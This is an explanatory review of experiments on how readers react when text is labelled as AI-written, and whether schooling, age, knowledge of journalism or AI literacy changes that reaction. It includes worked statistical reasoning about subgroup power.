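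Reactive devaluation is the better comparison for people who see AI companies as adversaries, and for arguments in which those companies have a stake. An AI-written case against regulating AI, posted by an AI company, deserves some of the wariness that people show towards an opponent's peace plan. For most other AI text, readers have no opponent in mind. They usually complain that they don't know who, if anyone, takes responsibility for the text, so their distrust is more like distrust of an unsigned letter than of an expert or an opponent.

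## Whether education changes the effect

The few relevant experiments give little support to the idea that people dismiss AI text out of ignorance and that education would make them do it less. In a direct test, schooling made no clear difference. People who knew more about journalism lost more trust in a news outlet when it disclosed its use of AI. The results for knowledge of AI are mixed.

"Education" can mean several things that don't always go together. Surveys usually record years of schooling, which is different from knowledge of the subject. A nurse who left school at 16 may judge an article on wound care better than a law professor. Knowledge of AI affects how a reader interprets the label. Trust in institutions such as science or the press is an attitude, like anti-intellectualism, and someone with a doctorate can lack that trust.

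Theory doesn't settle whether education should strengthen or weaken a label's effect. In the two-route model of persuasion, readers who can follow an argument rely less on cues about its author, so knowledge should make a label matter less. But knowledge also helps people draw conclusions from a label. For example, someone who knows how reporters check a story also knows which checks might be missing from a machine-written one.

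### Schooling and age

Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label made little difference overall to how persuasive policy messages were. They also estimated the label's effect within different groups of readers. This table shows those estimates in points on the 100-point scale of support. A negative figure means that the message moved people less when it carried the AI label.

| Readers | AI label compared with human expert | AI label compared with no label |
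|---|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | +0.56 | +0.96 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | −2.00 | −0.71 |
| Younger half | +1.14 | +1.70 |
| Older half | −3.13 | −1.36 |
| Low knowledge of the topic | −0.48 | +0.53 |
| Moderate knowledge of the topic | −2.67 | −0.96 |
| High knowledge of the topic | −3.16 | −2.29 |
| Low experience with AI | −1.61 | −0.20 |
| High experience with AI | −0.40 | +0.44 |

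The AI label had no significant effect in either education group. When the researchers used the full range of schooling instead of two groups, the label's effect still did not vary significantly with education, though the results were fairly close to significance (p = 0.079 against the human label and 0.061 against no label). Both estimates suggest that if schooling matters, more educated readers respond more negatively to the AI label.

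After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the only significant result was that the message moved the older half of readers 3.1 points less when it was labelled as AI-made than when it was labelled as human-made (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.8). The average participant was about 40, so many of these "older" readers were middle-aged.

The age result is weaker than it looks. Correcting for the two age groups tested raised its p-value from 0.022 to 0.044. But Gallegos and colleagues tested 12 subgroups across five traits, and applying the same correction to all 12 would raise the p-value to about 0.23. When they treated age as continuous, it did not significantly change the label's effect (p = 0.073).

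The AI label had a much smaller effect on older readers when it was compared with no label. The difference was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Some of the 3.1 points may therefore come from readers giving the human expert extra credit. Unfamiliarity with AI does not obviously explain the result either, because the label's effect hardly varied with how often people used chatbots.

Readers who know more about the topic may penalise AI more, but the figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group has a margin of error of almost 9 points. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the group may include people who were confident but not well informed.

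### How large a difference the experiment could miss

A non-significant difference between education groups is weak evidence that they react alike, because differences between groups are much harder to measure than overall effects. Suppose N people take part, half see each of two labels, and their responses have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the label's effect is

√[σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)] = 2σ ÷ √N.

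Now suppose half the participants are graduates. The label's effect among graduates rests on half as many people, so its standard error is √2 times as large, and the same goes for non-graduates. Subtracting one effect from the other combines both uncertainties, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The standard error of the gap is therefore

√2 × √2 × 2σ ÷ √N = 4σ ÷ √N,

or twice that of the overall effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. An experiment that is just large enough to detect the overall effect would need four times the sample to detect an education gap of the same size, and 16 times the sample to detect a gap half as large.

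The preprint by Gallegos and colleagues gives an interval of −2.89 to 0.80 for the difference between the AI and human labels. Dividing the interval's width by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.94, so the standard error of an education gap should be about 1.9. Combining the standard errors for the two education groups gives the same figure.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an education gap of about 5.3 points (about 2.8 times the standard error). That is more than half of the 9.7 points by which the messages moved people in total. If the true gap were 2.5 points, the chance of detecting it would have been only about one in four. Detecting a gap of 1.5 points, half the label effect the experiment was designed to detect, would have taken 16 times the planned sample, or about 24,000 people.

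The estimates are compatible with a sizeable extra penalty for the AI label among graduates, but not with a large extra penalty among people without degrees. Compared with the human label, the AI label did 2.6 points worse among graduates than among non-graduates, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.1 points better. Compared with no label, the interval runs from 5.4 points worse to 2.0 points better.

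The people without degrees in this sample had quite a lot of schooling, though. About 58% of the 1,601 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and most of the others had been to college. Only about five people (0.3%) had no high school diploma.

Gallegos and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only people with at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of 97% or more. So even the participants with little schooling were practised at reading instructions and answering questions about a text. People who struggle with dense prose might rely on the label much more, or they might welcome a machine that writes plainly. Online panels usually include too few of them to show which.

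### Readers who know how journalism works

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon measured two of the other traits, trust in the news and knowledge of how journalists produce it. They had 1,483 Americans each read one of three articles that an AI system had generated from published news reports. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the son of then US President Joe Biden. All carried the byline of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press".

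Some participants saw a note above the article saying that the outlet had used AI to generate it. Separately, some saw links at the end of the article to the original reports. Everyone then rated the outlet's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, as well as the article's accuracy and fairness.

The AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5, but it made no significant difference to how accurate or fair readers thought the article was.

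Before reading the article, participants said how much they trusted news in general and answered four questions about journalism, such as what a press release is. The label neither raised nor lowered trust in the outlet among people who distrusted the news, though Toff and Simon had expected them to welcome a machine as an improvement on journalists. Trust fell most among people who trusted the news most, and it fell only among participants who did well on the journalism questions.

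The estimated penalty is about 0.65 points for someone who answered all four questions correctly and zero for someone who got them all wrong. Each step up the five-point scale of trust in news added about 0.2 points to the penalty. The evidence for both patterns is modest, because they were statistically significant only after adjustment for other characteristics, such as age, schooling and news habits.

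This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance explained the effect. One reason may be that people who understand reporting know what a journalist would have done, such as phoning a source or questioning a press release. A list of sources could reassure readers who worry about whether such checking was done, but not those who object to machines on principle. This fits the results. The label lowered the outlet's score by about 0.6 points without a list of links and by about 0.3 with one, although that difference could be chance.

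Another possible reason is that people who answer factual questions correctly may read more carefully, and so be more likely to notice a label. In Todasco and Cesare's short-story experiment, about one person in seven could not correctly identify the stated author afterwards. If the less knowledgeable participants in Toff and Simon's experiment often missed the note, they would show no penalty, whatever they thought of AI.

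Trust may matter for a different reason from knowledge. Someone who already distrusts journalists has little trust to lose when a machine replaces them. The German experiment on flu vaccination found a similar pattern for trust in science. But trust in one institution doesn't predict attitudes to every use of AI. Toff and Simon cite a survey in ten European countries in which people with more trust in institutions were more positive about AI recommending news, while people with less trust in the media were more positive about AI doing news work.

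Toff and Simon also recruited through Prolific, and note that their sample was younger, more educated and more liberal than the American public. They warn that it may have included too few people from under-represented groups to describe those groups well, and that some people in them might welcome AI labels. They used education only as a control variable and did not test whether graduates reacted differently. Participants also could not decline to read an article, so the results concern whether readers discount labelled articles rather than whether they skip them.

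### Knowledge of AI

People who know more about AI might be more tolerant of it because they use it, or less tolerant because they know how it fails. In Toff and Simon's sample, 16% of those who had heard a lot about news organisations using AI thought AI wrote articles better than people do, compared with 9% of the others. Toff and Simon also cite experiments by Jang and colleagues from 2022, in which people who knew more about automated journalism preferred news presented as a machine's work, and younger people rated it more highly.

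Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found that people who considered themselves good with AI were more tolerant of AI authorship. The 261 participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each read four texts and rated the supposed author. AI had written all the texts, which covered 18 kinds of writing, including an apology letter, a diary entry and an encyclopedia article. The researchers then told participants what percentage of each text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again.

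The higher the stated percentage, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable people thought the author was, and the less interested they were in dealing with the author again. AI literacy reduced these effects, but different skills mattered for different ratings. For example, people who said they could use AI well lowered their competence ratings less, while those who said they could recognise AI lowered their trustworthiness ratings less.

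Three skills and five ratings gave 15 combinations in which literacy could have changed the effect of the percentage. Five were significant, all toward more tolerance. But Nakano and colleagues used the same data to decide which combinations to keep in the analysis, which tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are. All five ratings were of the author, so they don't show whether AI-literate readers took the text's arguments more seriously.

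An American experiment by Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger, described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, however, found that readers' AI literacy did not significantly alter the label's effect on how credible they found the source. The researchers gave 415 people a short fashion story from either Reuters or a marketing company's blog, labelled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The story's credibility averaged 3.85, 4.41 and 5.03 respectively on a seven-point scale.

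That null result is limited evidence because the label had made no significant difference to the credibility of the source in the first place. The label did affect the credibility of the story, but the researchers did not test whether literacy changed that effect. The experiment also had no unlabelled group, so it compares degrees of AI involvement rather than AI with no AI. People's opinions of AI predicted more than how well they thought they understood it. Those who considered it good at writing, editing and checking facts found the source more credible regardless of the label.

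In a conjoint experiment with 683 people, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026, *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*) varied which task a news organisation had used AI for. They found that every kind of disclosure reduced trust, and that the reduction depended partly on readers' knowledge of AI, their attitudes to it and their political position.

### Does understanding AI make it less appealing?

Nakano and colleagues, like the American researchers, asked people to judge their own AI skills. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly used tests with right and wrong answers instead, and found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. Undergraduates with lower scores, for example, were more willing to have AI help with their assignments. A comparison of 27 countries showed the same pattern.

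Contrary to this finding, between 64% and 74% of respondents in four surveys expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who understood AI better.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may feel awe when it seems to show humour or sympathy, while someone who knows about training data and pattern-matching is less impressed. People who knew less were keener to use AI even though they thought it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more were keener.

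If the same applies to reading, the effect of AI literacy might depend on the kind of text. Readers who know less about AI might be more open to an AI-written poem or letter of condolence, and those who know more to an AI-written summary of planning rules. But people who want to use AI may not want to read what others make with it. A student may be glad to have a chatbot write an essay but not want to read essays that chatbots wrote for other people. The pattern may also be weaker for text than for other uses of AI. In public data from one of the studies, AI test scores did not significantly predict how often people used text tools, after adjustment for demographics (p = 0.39).

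The difference between tests and self-ratings might explain some of the disagreement. People who call themselves skilled with AI may simply like it, which would make them forgiving of an author who used it. People who do well on a test know about AI but don't necessarily like it. An experiment could check this by giving the same readers both measures before showing them labelled and unlabelled text.

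Comparing people who know more with people who know less can't rule out that some other difference between them is responsible. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning who read their short explanation of generative AI. The explanation reduced the label's accuracy penalty. Their participants had also probably had less exposure to AI than Prolific users. In mid-2024, 53% said they had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure.

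However, the explanation taught people very little. They were told that AI could produce human-like writing and realistic images, that online news media had started using it, and that many people expected it to transform journalism, but not how a model works or why it makes mistakes. Learning that AI-written news was becoming normal may have reassured readers without making them any better at judging it. A lesson on how models invent references might have made them warier of the label instead.
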